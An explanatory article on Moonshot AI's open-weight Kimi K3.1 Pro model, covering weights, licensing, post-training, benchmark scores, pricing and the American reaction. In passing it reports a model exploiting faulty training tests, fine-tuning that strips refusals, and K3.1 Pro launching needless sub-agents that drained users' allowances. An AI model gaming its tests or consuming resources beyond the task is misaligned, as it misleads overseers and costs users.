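# The American reaction to Kimi K3.1 Pro and the gap between open and closed AI models

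## Open-weight models, closed models and Moonshot AI

On 23 October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large language model that scored close to the best publicly available American models. The company promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November so that anyone could download it. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and by 2026 the strongest American models were also restricted to certain users. The launch led people in Silicon Valley and Washington to argue over whether the limits on American models had slowed China at all.

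### What a download allows

A language model is a list of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to dials. During training, an algorithm adjusts them until the model predicts text well enough to write it. These numbers hold most of what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and a program to run them has the model.

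The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, on its own servers or those of approved partners. People use the model through an app or connect their software to it through a paid interface (an API). The developer sees the traffic, sets the price, and can turn a customer away or retire the model at short notice. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights publicly, usually on Hugging Face, a website that hosts such files.

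A company that downloads the weights can run the model on its own machines, without sending questions or documents to anyone else. It can keep using one version for years. It can also train the model further on its own data, which is called fine-tuning, and build a product on the result. O'Brien (2026) reported in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan* that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged that one of its top products was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anyone who can retrain a model can also weaken its safeguards by training it to stop refusing requests.

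Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but most people who use it will rent it from a company with the right servers. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, far more memory than any desktop computer has. Because the weights are public, many companies can offer the model, in competition with Moonshot and with each other. Some of those hosts will not need American chips, because Huawei has announced support for running the model on its own Atlas and Ascend systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

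Open-weight is also a narrower term than open-source, although politicians and journalists tend to use the two interchangeably. Open-source AI should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how it was built, whereas an open-weight release may leave the training data and the model's history unclear. Licences vary too. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) described the licence of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, but Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists the company's own "Kimi K3 License". K3.1 Pro also has its own licence. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends treating openness as a gradient that depends on the licence, the cost of running the model and access to the data, which seems right for models like these.

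James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that this obscurity should make organisations careful, because a model might somehow send their data back to its developer. The weights are only numbers and cannot do this alone, but the software that comes with them could. The sample instructions on Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, turn on an option that lets code from Moonshot's repository run on the user's computer. This is common for models with a new design, and users can reduce the risk by reading the code first or disconnecting the machine from the internet.

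Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. If Moonshot deleted its page tomorrow, every downloaded copy would go on working, with whatever faults it had at release. Closed models can be withdrawn because they sit on servers that their developers control. About a month before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). For an open-weight model, any precaution has to come before the release, which is why Moonshot says it removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data.

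### Post-training, distillation and mixture-of-experts

Developers train a model in stages. The first and longest stage uses a huge amount of text and other data to produce a base model, which is good at continuing any input it is given. The later stages are called post-training. For recent models, this is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program, a test scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever raised the score. Repeating this over many tasks turns a fluent text predictor into a model that can work through a task step by step.

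K3.1 Pro is a product of this second stage. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The October model is the same size as the July model. Anyone else with the July weights and enough chips could in principle have tried the same extra training.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It requires a large number of the other model's answers, but not its weights. A paying customer can collect those answers, so keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a closed model. The technique is common, and Anthropic has said that it can be legitimate. But in February 2026 the company accused three Chinese labs, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using it to extract Claude's abilities illicitly. Beijing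 calls such accusations "groundless", O'Brien reported.

In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of blocks called experts, and a small router picks only a few of them to process each token (a word or a piece of one). The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 896 experts, 16 of which run for each token, and 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of which are active. The active share of parameters, nearly 4%, is higher than the active share of experts, under 2%, because some parts of the network outside the experts run for every token.

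The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires, in training and in use. K3 therefore needs a lot of memory but fairly little arithmetic for its size, which suits a lab that is short of chips.

### Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's co-founder and chief executive, received his doctorate in 2019 from Carnegie Mellon University, where people remember him for his contributions to machine learning and his love of Pink Floyd. His former adviser, Russ Salakhutdinov, who once directed AI research at Apple, publicly congratulated him when K3 came out. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group (Liu, *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, 2026). By April 2026 investors valued Moonshot at $18 billion. Its latest two funding rounds had raised more than $1.2 billion, and its annual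 recurring revenue had passed $100 million, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). The leading American labs have raised far more.

The line of models that led to K3.1 Pro begins with Kimi K2. *Kimi K2* (Bai et al., 2025), Moonshot's July 2025 report, announced the release of both the base model and the post-trained one, so other developers could start from either. Moonshot released an updated K2 on 4 September 2025, K2.5 on 27 January 2026, K2.6 on 20 April and K3 on 16 July, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of how well AI models can recognise who wrote a text. Including K3.1 Pro, Moonshot released a new flagship about every three months in 2026.

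The models were also large. Moonshot AI claims on its launch page, *Kimi K3* (2026), that Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. For comparison, DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot also says that K3's design and training methods turn computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's.

K3 came out on 16 July in the United States and 17 July in Beijing, just as China's annual World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Three days later Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. It published the weights on 27 July, as promised, along with a technical report. That day it also released some of the software it uses to run AI agents at scale, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes.

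### Why Chinese labs publish and American labs mostly do not

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models and visited many of the Chinese labs, doubts that these labs believe in openness as a matter of principle. In *Kimi K3*, a July 2026 essay in Interconnects, he argues that most of them want to build the most capable model they can, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that they first released models openly for practical reasons. They needed users, attention and feedback, especially from developers around San Francisco, and free downloads were a way to get them.

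Scarce computing power is another practical reason to publish a model's weights. Lambert recalls that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when he joked that someone in their position at OpenAI might have a few thousand top Nvidia chips to work with. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that a lab that cannot serve all its would-be customers can let cloud companies elsewhere host its published model on hardware they have already paid for. The lab reaches more users without buying chips, and it can still sell subscriptions and API access. The halt in K3 subscriptions shows that Moonshot was short of computing power.

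Chan does not think that chip controls explain everything, and Alibaba's behaviour supports this view. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and used to keep its biggest models closed, as one would expect if labs publish models mainly because they lack servers. But the weekend after K3 appeared, Alibaba announced that its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 would have open weights. Given the timing, competition with Moonshot seems a better explanation for that change than a shortage of servers.

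Chinese open models appeal to users in many countries, especially developing ones, because they are often cheaper than American models, which are largely closed, according to NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). Companies and governments can also adapt them and run them on their own systems, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) identified as a selling point of K3. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the Shanghai conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a strategic opportunity for Beijing to make much of the world depend on Chinese technology while America offers few cheap, open alternatives.

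The Chinese state has encouraged this, though how firmly is debatable. Xi Jinping opened the conference in person on 17 July 2026, and in his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he urged his listeners to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Lambert read the speech as committing China's AI industry very directly to open source. He knew of no earlier public comment on the subject from a senior leader.

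One sentence from Xi is weak evidence for that. He did not mention weights or set any obligation for companies. His next point was about risk, and he called for laws, monitoring and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Still, Chinese companies try to follow remarks at this level, so a general endorsement from Xi probably makes open release safer for a lab like Moonshot. Schaefer's reading in DigiChina is more cautious than Lambert's. She thinks China is not ready to give up open source yet, but that the rising cost of training and the growing danger of releasing stronger models could change that, and she expects stricter testing before release. In the same collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points to media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models.

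An American lab that already has customers and enough chips to serve them has much less to gain from publishing its weights, and a lot of revenue to lose. Once a model's weights are public, any host can sell the same product, and the price drifts towards the cost of running it. Lambert argues in Interconnects that thinner margins leave the closed labs with less profit to put into the next model, and that investors who see this will value the labs lower and fund them less. Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, evidently had something similar in mind when he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that companies had already begun to move from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 came out.

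The safety argument for closed models is that their developers can watch for misuse, block an account, or fix a weakness after someone finds it, but can't do this for copies that people have downloaded. Lambert supports open models and thinks people have exaggerated the dangers so far, but he still considers it much safer if the very best models spend several months behind controlled access before open models catch up, because that gives everyone else some time to prepare.

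A closed lab has both safety and revenue reasons to keep its weights private, so its behaviour alone cannot show which counts for more. Some American companies do release open weights. Meta helped popularise them with Llama in 2023, and Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released an open model called Inkling on 15 July 2026, the day before K3. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models but keep their most capable systems closed. Chan thinks American labs are making a mistake if they leave open models to China, because developers around the world will build on whatever they can get most easily.

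Three releases come up again and again in the American argument:

- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through intermediate steps before it answers. American technology shares fell, and people have looked out for another "DeepSeek moment" ever since.
- July 2026: Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July.
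- October 2026: Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and by 5 November TechNode could report that the weights were out. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote on launch day that no open-weight model had scored so well against the frontier (the most capable models of the day) before. By 4 December the top closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead of it on the Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

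## What Kimi K3.1 Pro is and how it scored

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3, with about 104 billion active for each token, but has had extra post-training. It accepts text and images and outputs text. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, lists the model's context window, the amount of material it can process at once, as 1,048,576 tokens. Artificial Analysis's page *Kimi K3.1 Pro* estimates that this is about 1,500 A4 pages. Users can set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or max. Moonshot also sells a Highspeed version, which it says is just as capable and runs two to three times as fast.

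In a standard language model, the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones, stores data about every token it has read, so a long context window takes a lot of memory. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters*, K3 addresses this with Kimi Delta Attention, which is based on a technique called Gated DeltaNet. Methods of this type compress the earlier text into a store of fixed size. Deutscher presumes that K3.1 Pro also uses Kimi Delta Attention, which is likely because Moonshot made it by training K3 further.

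### Joint reinforcement learning

Moonshot credits the improvement to "joint" reinforcement learning, in which one model is trained on hundreds of kinds of task together, from repairing software to analysing company accounts. Models trained on one domain after another often lose some of an earlier skill while learning a later one.

Joint training is hard to run at this scale. An attempt at a long coding task may involve hundreds of commands, and each attempt needs its own sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can safely run programs. Some attempts finish much sooner than others, so chips sit idle unless the lab schedules the work well. The tests that score the attempts also need checking, because a model trained against a faulty test will learn to exploit the fault. Moonshot AI says it improved its software for all these jobs, so that each increase in computing power now brings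 "stable, predictable returns".

If that is true, Moonshot could probably improve the model again by repeating the process with more chips, and the supply of chips would matter more than any new idea. But Moonshot has not published evidence that would test this, such as a graph of scores against computing power. The launch post gives no information about training data or the amount of computing used (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Outsiders can measure how much the model improved, but they can't work out how much computing the improvement took or whether the next one would take more.

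Moonshot's launch post also describes a long internal run in which K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking. Over 167 "missions", the model examined its results and adjusted the controller until a simulated person who used to collapse within seconds could walk for 11.2 seconds. It also corrected 36 errors in the calculation of how the shoulder muscles exert force. Maier rightly treats this as an anecdote, because Moonshot chose which run to describe, but it shows what kind of work the extra training was for.

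### The weights and the licence

Moonshot AI released the weights for K3.1 Pro on time. The download page was live on Hugging Face on 4 November, with instructions for running the model. TechNode's report is dated 5 November, but it came out when it was still the evening of 4 November in California. Before the release, Moonshot had only promised to make the weights available, and Artificial Analysis listed the model as proprietary.

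The download page lists the model's licence as "kimi-k3.1-pro". Moonshot had tightened its licence terms between K2 and K3. In July 2025, it added a clause to Kimi K2's MIT licence requiring any company whose product had more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K3's licence requires a company with more than $20 million in *yearly* revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model as a cloud service. The blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

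If the K3.1 Pro licence keeps that clause, anyone can download and use the model, but most large hosts will have to negotiate with Moonshot before they can sell it. Moonshot would then have some control over the price, which developers normally give up when they publish weights. People running the model on their own machines would mainly be limited by hardware. Moonshot compresses its weights, but the K3 download was still 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter.

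### Artificial Analysis's results

The most useful launch scores come from Artificial Analysis, because the firm runs the tests itself and Moonshot does not sell through it. The version of its Intelligence Index that the firm used in October combines ten tests, covering areas including office work, coding, factual knowledge and physics. K3.1 Pro scored 55, against 44 for K3, 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. K3's score of 57 in July was on an earlier version of the index and can't be compared with these.

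Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, collected the firm's results on individual tests:

| Test | What it covers | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding and other work at a command line | 13% | 67% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks in business software | 58% | 73% | 70% |
| GDPval-AA | Realistic professional tasks | 1,534 Elo | 1,846 Elo | 1,866 Elo |
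| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| CritPt | Physics problems | 23% | 25% | 32% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 59% | 61% | – |

Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. By the standard formula, K3.1 Pro's 312-point lead over K3 means its work would win about 86% of direct comparisons. Opus 5.5 leads K3.1 Pro by only 20 points, so it would win about 53%.

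K3.1 Pro improved very unevenly, gaining 54 points on Terminal-Bench but only 2 each on CritPt and SciCode. If the index weighted its ten tests equally, Terminal-Bench would account for 5.4 of the 11 points K3.1 Pro gained overall. The weights differ, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that much of the gain came from one kind of work.

Part of this large jump may come from the length of the tasks. A long command-line task has many steps, and one bad mistake can spoil the result. If a model must get 20 steps right and is 90% reliable on each, it finishes the task about 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 98% reliability, it finishes about 67% of the time. Real tasks are messier, since a model can notice a mistake and go back, but a moderate improvement in reliability can still turn a very low score into a high one.

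The pattern also fits what Moonshot says it did. Terminal-Bench tasks, in which a model works through a job and a program checks the result, resemble the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Humanity's Last Exam depends more on what a model already knows, and K3.1 Pro got most of its knowledge from the same initial training as K3. Franzen concludes that the evidence that K3.1 Pro executes tasks better is stronger than the evidence that it improved equally in every kind of reasoning. K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 are only three points apart on the index, but they have different strengths. K3.1 Pro is ahead on the business-software test and on GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents (31% to 26%), and well behind on the academic and physics questions.

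### Second or fourth place

Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro fourth of 215 models on its Intelligence Index at launch, and Franzen gives the same position. Willison, however, placed it second on launch day, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53.

Willison's scores agree with everyone else's, so his ranking must differ because of which models he counted. Le Fil IA's *Le modèle chinois Kimi K3.1 Pro rattrape peu à peu Claude Opus* (2026), a machine-written summary of The Decoder's report, puts three models ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, all from Anthropic and Meta. Willison does not mention Meta. He may have been reading a chart on Artificial Analysis's page, where the charts show 27 of 709 models by default.

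Franzen lists Meta's Muse Wonder among the models that K3.1 Pro had overtaken on the index, but Le Fil IA places a Meta model ahead of K3.1 Pro. Meta may have had more than one version on the list, since Franzen also mentions a "Wonder Full", which narrowly beat K3.1 Pro on GDPval-AA. Either way, K3.1 Pro was second only on a shorter list of well-known models. It did score higher than the best OpenAI and Google models on the index that day.

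### Moonshot's own figures

Moonshot published a comparison of its own, with 14 tests. These are six of them, in percent, starting with the one where K3.1 Pro had its largest lead over Opus 5.5:

| Test | What it covers | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | Long coding projects | 51.7 | 42.5 | 46.3 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 | Questions about financial documents | 64.4 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
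| Agents' Last Exam | Difficult work for agents | 43.2 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| BenchCAD, with tools | Rebuilding 3D objects as code | 92.7 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific research at a command line | 38.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |

In the last row, K3.1 Pro is about 25 points behind Opus 5.5 and 30 behind Astra, even though the test resembles the one where it nearly matched Opus and beat Astra. This number is probably the most trustworthy in the table, because Moonshot had no obvious reason to make it look worse than it was. Moonshot says the new model improved in every domain, and K3.1 Pro may well be better at science than K3, but its gains in ordinary command-line work did not bring it close to the American models in scientific work. A laboratory choosing a model would care more about that gap than about the index.

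In the launch post, Moonshot also compares the model with K3 on its own tests. On a benchmark of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. On a set of prompts designed to provoke false statements, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. Moonshot warns that these prompts are deliberately difficult, so neither figure is an everyday error rate. Deutscher reports that K3.1 Pro was well behind Opus 5.5 and Astra on cybersecurity tests, after Moonshot removed security material from the model's training data.

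### Why the scores are not one controlled comparison

A benchmark score depends on more than the model. To work on a computer, a language model needs a harness, the program that gives it tools, passes on its commands and shows it the results. A better harness, more reasoning effort, a longer time limit or extra attempts can each raise the same model's score. A controlled comparison would hold all of these fixed and change only the model.

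Moonshot did not do this, as Maier shows from the footnotes to its launch post. It ran K3.1 Pro at maximum effort, mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The rivals' scores came from public leaderboards, other companies' publications and Moonshot's own runs. Some rivals may have had a harness that suited them better than Claude Code suits Kimi, and others a worse one, so it isn't clear whether the comparison helps or hurts Kimi.

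On OfficeQA Pro v2, when a competitor's model looked up the reference answers online, Moonshot scored the run as zero. The rule is fair, since a model that finds the answers hasn't done the analysis. But K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by only 2.2 points. If the rule lowered Opus's score by more than that, Moonshot's scoring decision put its own model first.

Chance also affects the scores. If a model has a 66% chance of solving each task in a test of 100 tasks, its score will typically vary by nearly five points from one run to the next. On a test of that size, the 0.7-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would be well within that variation. Artificial Analysis found K3.1 Pro in the lead on the same benchmark, with 67%, which is close enough to its other score of 65.7% for the two results to support each other. It is therefore unclear which of the top two models is better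 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but a gap of 25 points, as on Terminal-Bench Science, is too large to be due to chance and probably too large to be due to the harness.

Artificial Analysis comes closer to a controlled comparison because it runs every model through the same tests. Its comparison of K3 and K3.1 Pro is better controlled still, because the two models share a design and a developer. However, the firm ran its launch tests on Moonshot's paid service, before anyone else had the weights. A company that hosts the downloaded model with different software or heavier compression may get different results.

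### Price per token and cost per task

Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $10 per million output tokens, which it writes. Both prices are a third lower than K3's. They match the prices of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and are half those of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. The Highspeed version costs twice as much, the same as Opus. Input that the service has recently processed and cached costs $0.20 per million tokens in either version.

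Customers pay for tokens, but what they want is a finished task, and models differ a lot in how many tokens they use to finish one. Take a model that charges $2 and $10, and a rival that charges exactly twice as much, $4 and $20. Both have to fix the same fault in a program:

- The expensive model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 40,000. It costs $0.40 for input and $0.80 for output, $1.20 in all.
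- The cheap model tries several wrong ideas first, so it reads 400,000 tokens and writes 120,000. It costs $0.80 for input and $1.20 for output, $2.00 in all.

The model whose tokens are half the price costs two-thirds more for the job. It would have been cheaper only if it had used less than twice as many tokens as the other model. Failed attempts widen the gap. If the model with cheaper tokens succeeds half the time and the other succeeds 80% of the time, each successful repair costs $4.00 with the first and $1.50 with the second.

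Long tasks also use a lot of input, because an agent normally sends the whole history of its work back to the model at each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the model will have processed about 10.1 million tokens after 100 steps, although only 200,000 of them were new. That input would cost about $20 at Moonshot's full price, but about $2.40 with the old material cached, so the cache price can matter more than the advertised price for this kind of work.

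Something similar happened with K3 in July. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3 cost $0.94 per task on the Intelligence Index of the time, compared with $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. Four days later, the firm published results from AA-Briefcase, a test in which models produce spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of input files. On that test, K3 did much better work than Opus 4.8, but it cost more and took nearly an hour per task on average. A buyer who had looked only at the first result would have expected K3 to cost about half as much as Opus 4.8.

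Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $2.11 per task for K3.1 Pro on the October index. The firm calculates each test's cost from everything the model reads, caches and writes, divides it by the number of tasks, and averages the results by each test's weight in the index. The average includes failed tasks, so the cost per successful task is more than $2.11. The figure can't be compared with K3's $0.94 because the tests had changed since July.

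Opus 5.5, K3.1 Pro's closest rival, cost 2.8 times as much per task, according to 송 (2026), writing for the Korean news site Wikitree. This implies that Opus cost about $5.90 per task. Its tokens cost only twice as much as K3.1 Pro's, so the rest of the difference must come from how many tokens it used or how much of its input was cached.

송 also calls K3.1 Pro slow and long-winded, as Artificial Analysis does. It generated 150 million tokens in the index tests, against a median of 87 million for its comparison group. K3 generated more, 160 million, yet Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* describes it as only somewhat wordy. This is because the firm compared K3 with other large open-weight models, whose median was 140 million, but compared K3.1 Pro, which is still labelled proprietary, with models in its price range. K3.1 Pro was better than K3 and also a good deal cheaper to run. At list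 prices, its output for all the tests would have cost about $1,500, against $2,400 for K3.

Artificial Analysis measured K3.1 Pro's speed at 77 tokens per second, slightly below the average of 81. At that speed, a task that needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning and answers takes about 22 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for programs to run.

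## How Silicon Valley responded, compared with DeepSeek in 2025

American developers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's paid service from 23 October, twelve days before they could download it. Its scores surprised even people who follow open models professionally, but opinions of the model were more divided than those of K3 had been in July.

### First impressions

Willison, a programmer who tries out many new models on his blog, gave K3.1 Pro his usual test, which is to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, an image format written as code. He ran the test at low, medium and max effort and repeated it with K3 for comparison. He found the max-effort drawing "pretty solid", with the feet on the pedals and a good bicycle frame, although both legs were on the same side of the frame. The test is partly a joke, and one drawing is weak evidence about a model that people mostly want for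 long coding jobs.

Lambert (2026) discussed the model with Florian Brand, who works on AI evaluations at Prime Intellect, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast from two days after the launch. Brand said that earlier Kimi models had always lived up to expectations, but he found this release "kind of weird". Lambert called the scores crazy and thought everybody was still surprised by them. But when he asked for people's impressions on X, many replied that the model did not seem great, and others that it was fine. He tentatively guessed that it was "a tiny bit RL fried", meaning that heavy reinforcement learning had made it good at tasks like those in its training and a little worse in general use. He thought K3 had the opposite fault, because it felt like a big model with too little post-training.

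That guess fits the model's uneven scores, which rose sharply on Terminal-Bench and hardly at all in physics. But people who reply to a social media post two days after a launch aren't a representative sample, and annoyed users are more likely to reply. Their complaints are little more than a reason to test the model on one's own work.

Huxiu's *Kimi半年三次道歉* (2026), an article from the magazine China Entrepreneur whose title means "Kimi apologises three times in half a year", describes Moonshot subscribers who used up their allowances very quickly. One subscriber on the 199-yuan plan asked K3.1 Pro to review the architecture of a project. The model started five sub-agents (copies of itself that work on parts of a job), which used up a five-hour allowance in about fifteen minutes. At 4 a.m. on 26 October, Moonshot apologised for "unnecessary" consumption, gave subscribers back up to a quarter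 of their monthly allowance, and said it was reducing needless sub-agent calls and the length of the model's output.

According to Huxiu, K3.1 Pro used 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens as K3 on the same task. Since each token cost a third less, a customer paying by the token would have paid between 7% and 60% more. But Artificial Analysis had found that K3.1 Pro used slightly fewer tokens than K3 in its tests. Both findings can be right if much of the waste came from how Moonshot's own app split up jobs, as the apology suggests. In that case, a company hosting the model itself could avoid much of the extra cost.

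In July, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose long reviews of new models are widely read in the industry, called K3 a very good model in *On Kimi K3* but told readers not to get carried away. He expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks and put it at least four months behind the best closed models, with six as his median guess. The doubts about K3.1 Pro in October were therefore not new, and developers had learned from several releases to wait before trusting benchmark charts.

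### The paid-promotion allegation

On 24 October an X user called Elshayib accused Moonshot of paying foreign influencers to promote the model and asking them not to label their posts as paid partnerships. The evidence was a screenshot of what appeared to be the company's instructions to promoters. Franzen included the claim, as an allegation, in the headline of VentureBeat's launch report. Lambert said on 25 October that, as far as he knew, nobody had corroborated it. Moonshot had not responded by the time China Entrepreneur's article, which Huxiu republished on 30 October, went to press.

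One uncorroborated screenshot is not enough to prove the allegation. Lambert thought many companies did the same thing and that none should. Brand said some recent launches, including American ones, showed obvious signs of artificial promotion, such as posts with thousands of reposts but only a few hundred likes. If the allegation is true, it casts doubt on some of the early praise on X, but not on Artificial Analysis's independent scores.

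Moonshot had a reason to want a launch that drew attention. Huxiu cites foreign press reports that investors had valued the company at about $50 billion before its latest funding round, nearly three times its April valuation, and that it had filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong, perhaps as early as the first quarter of 2027. An unnamed AI investor told China Entrepreneur that the company marketed aggressively abroad, and that its product and engineering sometimes failed to keep up with its models. That lag may also explain why Moonshot kept apologising for usage limits, as it did on 22 April, after K2.6, and again on 19 July, after K3.

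### R1, K3 and K3.1 Pro

The obvious comparison for any strong Chinese release is with DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. The table sets the three launches side by side.

| Measure | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Very high, from a lab few people knew | High, from a lab known for cheap coding models | Lower, though the scores beat expectations |
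| American shares | Nasdaq down about 3% and Nvidia about 17% on 27 January | Nasdaq down 1.4% on 17 July | Hard to separate from other news that week |
| Press | Worldwide news | Alarm in the general and business press | Scores, the promotion allegation and the apology |
| Rivals | OpenAI promised to bring releases forward | Alibaba opened Qwen 3.8; OpenAI cut prices in August | More American open-weight models, probably planned earlier |

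DeepSeek had grown out of a side project at a hedge fund, and hardly anyone had heard of it, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), which puts the loss to American technology shares at $1 trillion. Nvidia fell much further than the market because investors feared that if a small lab could train a good model cheaply, everyone would need fewer chips. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), an analysis by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that shares tied to AI spending soon recovered. It also says, with some exaggeration, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

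K3 was a much more useful product than R1, but it had a smaller effect on the market. Fortune reported that Meta's shares had fallen by more than 2.4%. The Nasdaq fell 1.4% on 17 July, but it moves that much on many days for unrelated reasons, so K3 may account for only part of the fall. Share prices were also an indirect measure of the reaction to K3, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in July. A Wall Street investment chief quoted by TNW, a technology news site, called K3 an "inflection point" that was bad for those two companies and good for everyone else. An investor who agreed might even have bought shares in companies that use AI.

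Press coverage in July was full of alarm. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described awe among developers and worry in Silicon Valley and Washington. O'Brien's *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment*, an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, made the comparison with DeepSeek in its headline. Ji and Pedone wrote in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that the gap between the United States and China might be closing faster than expected. Analysts in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* went further, putting the gap at "a matter of weeks".

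Several prominent people used K3 to support their own causes. TNW reported that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, blamed immigration. Advocates of looser immigration rules have in mind people like Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh and founded his company in Beijing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, called for a congressional investigation. According to Scientific American, Dean W. Ball of OpenAI wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". Ball was not a neutral observer, since his employer sells access to closed models, but the concern that nobody will pay for research if the results are free is real.

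The reaction to K3.1 Pro was more technical. People argued about token use, the choice of benchmarks and the promotion allegation, while TechCrunch's analysis of the launch discussed whether restricting American models had slowed Chinese labs. The simplest explanation for the calmer tone is familiarity. R1 came from an unknown lab, but K3 came from a known one, and K3.1 Pro was an upgrade of a model that Americans had been using for three months. Lambert thought everyone was still surprised by the scores, so familiarity seems to have reduced the alarm about China more than the surprise.

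Doubts about how the model performed in practice probably mattered less. Mowshowitz had raised the same doubts about K3, yet people were still alarmed in July. The wait for the weights cannot explain the difference, because people had waited eleven days for K3's.

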